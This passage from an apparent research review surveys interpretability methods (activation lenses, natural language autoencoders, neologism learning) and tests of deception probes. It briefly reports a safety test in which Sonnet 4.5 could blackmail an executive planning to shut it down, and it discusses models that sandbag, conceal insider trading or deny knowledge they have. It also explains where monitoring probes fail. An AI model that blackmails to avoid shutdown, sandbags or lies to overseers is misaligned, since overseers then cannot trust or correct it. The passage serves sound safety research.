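| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |

The main difficulty is finding the right candidate phrase. When Gong and colleagues supplied the phrase, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of questions, depending on the model and the lens. When they didn't, the phrase was often missing from the candidates. The search also accounts for most of the advantage over the template lens. Dividing the second column by the first gives 84% to 88% for each method, so once the methods have found a phrase, they rank it highly about equally often.

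The search uses the original text as well as the activation, so a candidate can be a good guess from the text without being in the activation. Given the text and the correct first token, the models completed the phrase correctly 89.9% of the time. The separate scoring step is meant to catch such guesses. Gong and colleagues tested this step by keeping the candidates fixed and replacing only the activation, which moved the ranking towards the phrase that fitted the new activation.

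Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not represent "black hole" as an intermediate step before answering "event horizon". It might have learned the answer directly from descriptions like the one in the question. But their experiments give some evidence that the models do use the intermediate step. When they replaced one phrase's vector with another's, the answer matching the new phrase entered the top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions.

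### Describing an activation in sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the ranked list with a written description. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average of

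|h − R(z)|²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The score is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average |h − R(z)|²) / (average |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

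The 6% to 7% for the J-space measures only what a sum of 16 token vectors can reproduce, so comparing it with this score doesn't show that full sentences capture ten times as much. The reconstructor contains the early and middle layers of a language model, so it can compute an activation from a description much as the original model computed it from the text. A good summary of the text may be enough for it to do this. Before the main training, both networks learned from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written without seeing any activations, and this alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

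The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while the score rose. The final versions don't seem to hide information in a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

The verbalizer's output contains invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, it included a false claim that the text mentioned a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

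The reconstructor is only a weak check on whether the claims in a description are true. Deleting a true claim usually increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Deleting a false claim also increased the error more if the claim was related to the text. A wrong detail on the right theme can therefore help the reconstruction, so there is little training pressure to remove it.

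These checks all concern claims about the text, which can be compared with the text itself. To test claims about what the model is planning or suspects, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Adding the word "mouse" to the description might just have made the model more likely to write "mouse", but a second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions rewarded even numbers, but it was asked for an odd one, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often, although the edit mentioned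 no particular number.

### What each method can miss or invent

| | J-lens | Concept Lens | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can name | Single tokens | Phrases whose first token the lens ranks high enough | Anything that fits in a short text |
| What it can miss | Longer names, relations between concepts, automatic behaviour | Phrases that the search never proposes | Information that the model can't put into words |
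| How it can mislead | Fragments, or words that the current behaviour doesn't use | Plausible phrases suggested by the text | False details, or inferences that the activation doesn't contain |
| Cost of reading | One matrix multiplication per layer | About 4 seconds for 52 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model | About 500 generated tokens per activation |

The J-lens is the best suited to continuous monitoring because it takes little compute and doesn't generate a description of the activation. The autoencoder is better for generating hypotheses to check by other means. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. All three methods express what they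 find in words, so a concept with no human name might appear only as scattered tokens or a roundabout description.

Developers would most like to use these methods to find out whether a model recognises a safety test without saying so. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and J-lens tokens such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared as it read the scenario. The vectors for these and related words affected the model's behaviour, at least in this test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed them, the share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180.

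In an independent test, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. The researchers then tried to predict from earlier activations whether the symbol would appear, using ten linear probes, 22 scores based on the J-lens, and models trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods predicted it reliably.

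The label itself may explain part of the failure. When the prompt identified the model as the kind that uses the symbol §, it produced § on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, which is also an evaluation. Adding to the prompt that this was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. Without that addition, the model seems to respond mainly to whether the input looks like an exam question. Donnelly and colleagues built their J-lens scores from words about evaluation and deployment, so the scores could easily miss a state closer to "exam question".

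## Do models use concepts that people have no word for?

English has no single word for "looks like an exam question", but the concept is easy to describe, and Donnelly and colleagues could have built a score for it if they had thought of it. Other states might be harder to describe. How much that difficulty matters for a monitor depends on how far the model's concept is from the ones people already have.

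Some human concepts, such as "things to save from a fire", have no single word. A developer can describe such a concept in a phrase, label examples of it and train a probe in the usual way.

People might also lack a concept but be able to learn it, as chess players have learned plans from computers. Somebody then has to find the concept in the model before anyone can label examples of it. Finally, a model might use a distinction that no person could grasp. People couldn't label examples of it by judgement, but researchers might still detect it by measuring its effects inside the model.

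### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should coin words for what they find in models. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People and models divide up the world differently. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game it went on to win against the champion Lee Sedol. Even a concept that people and models seem to share, such as positive sentiment, probably has different boundaries in each.
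2. Understanding and controlling a model are therefore problems of communication. People need to tell the model what they mean, and to learn what its internal states mean.
3. Communication needs a middle level of detail. A full record of a model's calculations is too detailed to be useful, and "it doesn't mind giving up pieces for a better position" is too vague to predict a chess program's next move. Words that survive in a language, such as "doomscroll", tend to be specific enough to inform and general enough to use often.
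4. Familiar words encourage people to see what they expect. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked sentiment fairly well and called it the sentiment neuron. A new name would have been a reminder that the unit's concept only overlaps with the human one.
5. New words combine with old ones. Once a word exists, people can ask for more of the thing, less of it, or the thing without some other property.

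The first step is a premise that Hewitt and colleagues don't try to prove. The fourth step applies directly to probes, because calling a probe's output "deception" makes it easy to forget that the output may not cover the same cases as the human term. But even with a new name, someone would still have to find out which cases it covers.

Hewitt and colleagues largely accept the objection that people can describe anything new with enough old words. But they argue that long descriptions get in the way, as they would if people had to explain what a house is every time they mentioned one. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the title's claim that understanding is impossible without them.

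### Teaching a model a new word

Neologism learning adds a word to a model without changing anything else. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, used it on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model:

1. Add a token to the vocabulary, and copy its input embedding from a neutral word such as "accurate".
2. Take 700 ordinary questions and add "Give me a ___ answer" to each, with the new token in the gap. Pair each question with a response that shows the concept, such as a one-sentence answer, and with one that shows the model's usual behaviour.
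3. Adjust the embedding to make the first response more likely and the second less likely, and leave every other number in the model fixed.

For a response y, let r(y) = log [p(y)/p₀(y)], where p(y) is its current probability and p₀(y) its probability before training. The training reduces

−log σ(β·[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]) − log σ(β·r(chosen)),

where β is a positive constant. The first term falls as the gap between the two responses widens. The second falls only if the chosen response itself becomes more likely, so making the rejected response very unlikely isn't enough.

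When the new word isn't in the prompt, the model behaves exactly as before. Across seven simple concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples.

Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma what the new words meant. For a token trained to produce single-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" among the synonyms. They tested this by putting "lack" in place of the token, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The prompt "Give me a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reducing the median from 37 sentences to 4. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma wrote little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms.

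The test confirms that "lack" shortens answers in both models. But people might interpret the word the same way, since someone asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that the answer should be minimal. Asking for any particular kind of answer may also make answers shorter. In the experiment on short texts, "accurate" closed 27% of the gap in length, although it was the neutral word that the embedding had started from. The form of the request can't explain everything, though, since asking for "a record answer" didn't reduce the number of sentences at all. The synonyms may also partly reflect where the embedding started. Two that Gemma gave for the token that started from "accurate" were "exact" and "precise", which mean nearly the same thing and closed 36% and 48% of the gap. The token for flattering answers started from "single", and its synonyms included "unique" and "unmatched".

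Descriptions of learned tokens worked better than synonyms. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma a set of questions about each token, had a stronger model condense the replies into an instruction, and used the instruction in place of the token. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 25% for the most common synonym. So a model can partly explain in English what a learned token does, although nobody trained it on such explanations.

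Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B. Their tokens closed 95.5% of the gap for short answers and 69.2% for answers suited to children. When asked about the second token, the model sometimes made up words such as "poornessily". The researchers suspect that the model produced these words in place of the new token, which it had never learned to output, so they may not be names for machine concepts.

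All of these concepts came from people, so the experiments don't show that models have concepts of their own. Hewitt and colleagues came closer in the earlier paper, where they trained a token on answers that Gemma had scored highly. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the request was for "extremely" whatever the token meant, and 3.2 when it was for "extremely not". The standard is Gemma's, but people can still describe it as what Gemma rates highly.

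### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it could well have developed concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters:

1. Find candidates. AlphaZero compares possible sequences of moves before it plays. Take a sequence it chose and one it rejected, and look for a vector v, with most of its numbers zero, such that

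v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) at every step t,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the chosen and rejected sequences. The vector may then stand for whatever made the chosen plan better.

2. Keep what is teachable. Collect other positions that fit the vector, and train an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them. This student must start out choosing the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. Then test it on new positions, and compare it with a student trained on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

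3. Keep what is new. Test whether the vector is easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on human games. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates were left.

4. Teach people. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

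The grandmasters' answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 25% | 47% |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn could attack it, and retreated to e3 only after the pawn advanced. That advance weakened the black king's defences, so it was worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. Experts knew each part of this plan, but the combination went against the usual principles. The grandmaster's score for the concept this puzzle illustrates rose from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four.

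Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Each concept had only four puzzles before and four after, so the five failures are weak evidence that people couldn't learn those concepts. The successes are also hard to interpret, because the grandmasters may just have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level already look for such moves. The grandmasters had no comparison group like the one in step 2, where some students learned from random positions. Giving other grandmasters random AlphaZero puzzles with solutions would show how much of the gain came from the particular concepts.

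The study provides good evidence that a machine can have useful concepts that experts lack but can learn. It provides little evidence about concepts beyond human understanding, because the search kept only those that another player could learn from examples.

### Could a model have concepts nobody can grasp?

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, call a distinction inside a model a xeno-representation if people have no adequate concept for it. They write M for all the distinctions a model represents and uses, and H for those that people can relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are the rest:

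X = M \ H.

To belong to M, an internal state has to track some regularity across contexts and play a part in the model's computation. Researchers could establish both without knowing what the state means. A good candidate for X would be a state that they can find repeatedly and that has specific effects when they change it, but that no description fits well.

This definition covers concepts that people could learn as well as ones they couldn't. AlphaZero's plans would have been in X until grandmasters learned them. Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples, and some of these also seem learnable. One is a feature that activates on deceptive promises, deceptive cadences in music, and late steps in a program that change its result. "Violated expectation" roughly describes this feature, and with enough examples people might well find a better description.

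To show that a model's possible distinctions outnumber human descriptions, Pierucci and colleagues use an argument about the sizes of infinite sets:

1. Any set of internal states counts as a property. For example, "the refusal direction is above 2" picks out one such set.
2. People describe properties with finite strings of symbols, and all such strings fit in one numbered list.
3. If there are infinitely many possible states, the list can't include every property. Take a sequence of different states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and let P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on be the properties on the list. Now form a new set that contains sₙ exactly when Pₙ doesn't. This set differs from every property on the list.
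4. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to anything with infinitely many possible values, including the temperature of a cup of tea. The set in step 3 is arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect a model to respond to it. Pierucci and colleagues agree that only experiments can show which properties a trained model uses. The argument shows that indescribable properties are possible, but it doesn't make it more likely that a model has one.

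Real models store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and a long enough list of states could describe any property. Most properties would still have no short description. Suppose a model's state is ten numbers, each either on or off. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties. That is about 10³⁰⁸ properties, but there are only about 10¹⁴⁸ strings of up to 100 characters in an alphabet of 30 symbols. A trained model can only use properties that its weights compute, though, and the weights are themselves a finite description. People might be unable to understand that description, but a counting argument can't show this.

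Pierucci and colleagues have a better argument about how researchers search. They ask why researchers keep finding sentiment, refusal and deception if models could represent so many things, much as Fermi asked why nobody has seen aliens in such a large universe. They answer that the methods mostly find what people look for. Probes can find only concepts that someone has thought to label, and researchers usually judge even sparse autoencoders by whether people can name the features.

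This is a good reason not to treat successful probes as evidence that most of a model's concepts are human ones, but it isn't evidence that X is large. Unreadable lens lists and features that nobody can name might be xeno-representations, errors in the method, or mixtures of familiar concepts.

### Do separately trained models converge?

Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, and doing this well requires many of the distinctions people make. Developers then train the models further on human instructions and ratings. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this training should make a model's concepts overlap greatly with human ones, but they point out that a model could also develop other distinctions as intermediate steps.

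Models may learn some of the same concepts as people without training on human data. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could predict many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, which learned without human games. People and AlphaZero play by the same rules, so some concepts may be useful to any strong player.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed something similar for neural networks in general. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. To test this, they gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. They found each image's k nearest neighbours among the other images and each caption's among the other captions, then measured the fraction that matched. If three of ten neighbours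 matched, the overlap was 0.3. The average overlap was higher for more capable language models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can look more alike by chance. Some measures of similarity rise with the number of values in each activation, even for unrelated data. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more layers to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and recalculated the best match each time. They set a threshold τ that random pairings rarely exceed, and converted the original score s to

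(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or to zero if s was below τ. If s = 0.5 and τ = 0.4, the corrected score is only 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, which compares the similarities between all the items at once, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

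Others dispute what this comparison shows. Unlike neighbour overlap, linear CKA covers the whole set of items and depends on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two properties using minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree joins all the items with the shortest total length of links, so it covers the whole set, but two models can share links without agreeing on their lengths. After the correction, the share of common links also rose with capability. When the lengths had to match closely too, the trend flattened for both trees and neighbours. This evidence suggests that models agree about relations across the whole set but differ on distances.

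The latest analysis weakens both conclusions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links that the models' trees shared, so the tree result mostly repeats the neighbour result. They also found that the correction could remove the trend in CKA because it used the best match over all layers. At a fixed middle or final layer, the corrected score still trended in the same direction with language-model size. They therefore consider convergence across the whole set an open question.

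Even the neighbour result depends on the number of items. Shi and colleagues report that Koepke and colleagues found the overlap collapses in larger collections if k, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same. This is partly because the test becomes stricter. The ten nearest of 1,000 images might all show dogs, while the ten nearest of a million might all show the same breed in the same pose. When k grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable. This would fit models that agree more on broad groupings than on fine distinctions.

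Researchers also disagree about what convergence would mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what models converge towards. Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis can't be tested until someone specifies which differences between representations count. Some measures ignore any difference that a reversible linear transformation could undo. If each activation has at least as many numbers as there are items in the test, such a measure usually can't distinguish between any two models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that the similarities could be partly spurious and calls for evidence about how models use their representations in tasks.

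Even if models converged completely, they could all share xeno-representations, which are concepts that people lack. The convergence tests also use images with captions that people wrote, so they mostly measure agreement about things people already describe.

A more direct test would start with features that appear in several separately trained models and affect their behaviour. People would try to predict from a short description where each feature is active. If they succeeded, they probably already had the concept, with or without a word for it. If they succeeded only after studying many examples, as the grandmasters did, the concept was learnable. Features that nobody could predict even then would be the first real candidates for concepts beyond human understanding, though better teaching might still help.

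## Do safety probes follow the named concept or the wording around it?

Developers who want to detect deception already have a word for it, but the word covers several things. A speaker can say something false by mistake, say something they know is false as part of a game, or mislead people with statements that are all true. Here are some examples for a language model:

| What the model writes | Is it false? | Does the model believe otherwise? | Is it meant to mislead? |
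|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong date that it learned from its training text | Yes | No | No |
| "The Earth is flat", in the role of a flat-earther | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I don't know", about something it does know | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| A true answer that leaves out a serious defect | No | No | Often |

In many training sets these three properties occur together, so a probe could learn any of them and still get a high score. If it learns a different property from the one the developer intended, it fails because the human term is ambiguous. If it learns something outside the table, such as the phrase "I don't know", it is following a surface cue. Better training data can remove a surface cue, but the developer still has to choose which column to detect.

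### Honest and deceptive instructions

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it was trained:

1. Take a simple statement of fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth."
2. Put it after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and again after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
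3. Feed the statement to the model as if the model had written it, and leave out the last five tokens. The text then breaks off before it is clear whether the whale is the largest or the smallest.
4. Train a linear probe on the activations at the remaining tokens to tell which instruction came first.

The words of the answer are the same in both classes, so the probe has to learn from what the instruction does to the model's state. The instruction could make the model intend to deceive, but it could also make it play a dishonest character.

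The probe worked well on situations quite unlike its training data, such as a model hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging), with an AUROC above 0.96. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from individual tokens instead of from the average score of each answer. With the threshold corrected, detection in role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%, which is still good for such a simple probe.

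### One deception probe or several?

The same recipe does much worse on some other models and datasets. On answers from Gemma 2 9B, Natarajan and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.518 for sandbagging. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the AUROC was only 0.374 for questions about known facts.

The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance across 2,000 trained probes. The facts, layer and selection of tokens together explained less than 6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

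The result doesn't establish Natarajan and colleagues' conclusion that these probes detect intent and not content. A new instruction can change the wording as well as the kind of deception, and the share of variance doesn't separate the two. The facts were also all short general statements, so their content varied little.

Their next experiment bears more directly on whether deception is a single concept. They took 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies, from an existing list and wrote an instruction pair for each. They then tested the probes on ten datasets.

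| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 kinds for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Matching probes to datasets gained 0.108, while the best universal probe gained 0.032. The 0.108 is somewhat inflated because the highest of 16 scores is partly luck, but luck can't explain all of the gain. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

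The human names for kinds of deception were only a rough guide to which probe would work. The researchers generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe beat the original one on 12 of them, but was among the top three on only eight. The scores of six probes were closely correlated (0.84 to 0.97), even though they included probes for forgery, evasion and white lies, which most people would consider different things. Probes therefore seem to distinguish several kinds of deception, but fewer than 16, and with different boundaries from the human categories.

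In one case, the model had to play a Boeing spokesperson who protects the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked about software problems with the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to lie openly did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

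### Lies and lines

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected honest texts that look deceptive, such as an actor saying "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week", and ran two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on them. One was the instruction-pair probe, and the other was trained on scenes in which a character has a reason to lie.

Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the texts in which the model was sarcastic, played "wrong answers only" or recited a line in a rehearsal. They flagged less than 36% when it played an alien, or when it paraphrased or translated someone else's lie. When it played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the instruction-pair probe flagged 4% of the texts and the role-play probe flagged 96%.

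These errors have different causes. In "wrong answers only", the model's answers are meant to be false, so a falsehood detector should flag them. They are false alarms only if the detector is supposed to find an intention to mislead. The rehearsal is a clearer case of probes following a surface cue. Gupta and colleagues took the lines from examples of real deception and changed only the situation around them, and the probes still flagged nearly all of them. In the peasant example, two probes from the same team, both meant to detect deception, disagreed almost completely, which shows how much the result depends on the training set.

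The low rates may make the probes look better than they are. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so the probes have no falsehood to detect. The paraphrase also includes remarks such as "Here's a paraphrased version of the response", which would dilute a score averaged over the whole answer.

### Falsehoods in character

A user who asks about the Moon landing gets the same false claim whether the chatbot is lying or playing a conspiracy theorist. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the statement fits the character the model is playing.

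A probe can't meet both this standard and Gupta and colleagues' standard. Von Klinski and colleagues want a high score when the model plays a medieval physician and states a medieval error, while Gupta and colleagues want a low score when it plays a medieval peasant who does the same. Each group would count the other's ideal detector as a failure, because they use the same word for different targets.

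Von Klinski and colleagues had three models play 15 such characters, including a flat-earther, an astrologer and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and collected 8,916 answers. They tested eight probes from earlier work. In the simpler test, every false answer came after an instruction to play a character and every true one came after the usual assistant instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction alone. In the harder test, both true and false answers came after the instruction to play the character.

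They then built three more tests, each with a cue that pointed the wrong way:

- Likelihood. The prompt contains examples in which wrong answers earn points, so the model expects another wrong answer.
- Character's belief. The instructions describe a person who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but don't tell the model to say it.
- Obedience. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The answer "[11]" is wrong but follows the format, while "(13)" is right but doesn't.

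The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
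| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the obedience test, every earlier probe scored below chance except one, whose scores were reversed in the simpler test. The probes apparently score answers that follow instructions as honest. That would also explain the Boeing error, because the truthful spokesperson was disobeying the spirit of the instructions.

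The new probe learned from simple true and false statements and from questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly. In those questions, the false answer is both obedient and likely, so neither obedience nor likelihood helps the probe identify the true answer. The same remedy, breaking the correlation in the training data, worked for most of Klein's nuisance properties.

Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove those cues. The 0.98 on the harder character test is better evidence, although the false answer also fits the instructions in that test. Some cues probably remain undiscovered. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but 0.17 on the harder character test.

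The new probe also detects falsehood rather than deception in the everyday sense. It would presumably flag sarcasm and false statements made in games, but nothing in its training would lead it to flag a true answer that leaves out a serious defect.

### When a lie and an honest answer are the same sentence

Whether "I do not know the answer" is a lie depends on whether the model knows the answer. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) includes a dataset that asks models whether they know the answers to hazardous questions, and they sometimes deny knowledge they have shown elsewhere.

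In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) added three kinds of lie to the benchmark's usual training data: fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They tested the resulting probes on four of the benchmark's datasets, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. On the dataset of false denials, five types of probe had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19, meaning they usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. But a probe trained on half of that dataset and tested on the other half reached about 0.95.

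Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents false denials and direct fabrications in opposite ways, but a simpler explanation is that the probes may be responding to wording. In Llama's version of the dataset, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, and most of the honest answers are not. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) calculated that flagging every denial, without using any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe trained on this dataset could therefore do very well from wording alone, while one that had learned elsewhere to associate modest answers with honesty would do very badly.

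To remove the wording cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama 3.3 70B, 78 of these answers were lies and 112 were honest. They tested directions built by having the model play deceptive and honest characters. One set of characters included people who deny what they know, and this had improved the ranking of lies on the full dataset. With the wording held fixed, the three main directions did no better than random directions could on Llama and Qwen. On Gemma they were at the edge of the range of random directions, and on Mistral one was above it. Much of the earlier improvement had come from the words of the denial.

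Al Zami and colleagues then looked in the activations for the knowledge that makes a denial false. They had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the tested model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about private details that were never recorded. They inserted the same denial after each question and subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. The resulting knowledge direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on a fourth.

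This direction gives a clue to whether the model knows the answer, but it doesn't detect lying. Anyone can see from the text whether the model denies knowing it. At least for this kind of lie, checking for knowledge and denial separately may work better than looking for a single "lie" state. The direction may not measure knowledge alone, because the two sets of questions also differed in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. A second version, built from better-matched questions, met all 11 criteria the researchers had set in advance, although the classifier could still tell those questions apart 86% of the time.

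Moustafa and colleagues found some further evidence that lies differ. The best kind of lie to train on depended on the dataset and the layer, and a mixture of all three kinds was never the best. But they didn't test thoroughly for statistical significance, so the exact ranking of the three kinds means little.

### What a score below chance means

An AUROC of 0.12 can look like a sign that the model is hiding the truth from the probe. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that the choice of training examples can produce the same result. The experiment is a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret digit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true digit and a rival the other one:

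| Secret digit is 1 | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| True digit | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the model should give | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on conversations with allies may have learned either the true digit or the required answer, because the two are identical in those conversations. With rivals they are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for the true digit is a, its AUROC for the required answer is 1 − a.

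Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true digit in conversations with rivals, so it almost perfectly detected the required answer instead. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000, so the true digit could still be read. But this second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the digit, the probe may have read a stored copy rather than anything like a belief. Jayabahu claims only that a score below chance can't show that a model has lost or hidden the truth, not that the failures on other benchmarks have this cause.

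Activations may contain information that a probe misses in more realistic cases too. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played lies in Llama 3.1 8B. It had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then reduced the activations to 100 directions and searched for the few that carried over best to each new dataset. With about 15 of these directions, and weights still learned only from role-play, the probe performed nearly as well as one trained on the new dataset.

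That search used labelled examples from the new dataset, which a developer often won't have. To avoid needing them, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the texts at both ends of each direction and judge whether the contrast was general or specific to the role-play scenes. Keeping only the 19 most general directions raised the AUROC to 0.881 for insider trading, but only to 0.662 for sandbagging. So surface cues seem to explain most of the failure on insider trading. Sandbagging may be harder to detect with a probe trained on role-played lies because it is a different kind of deception, although poor judgements by the language model could also explain the small gain.

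### Lies on request and lies from training

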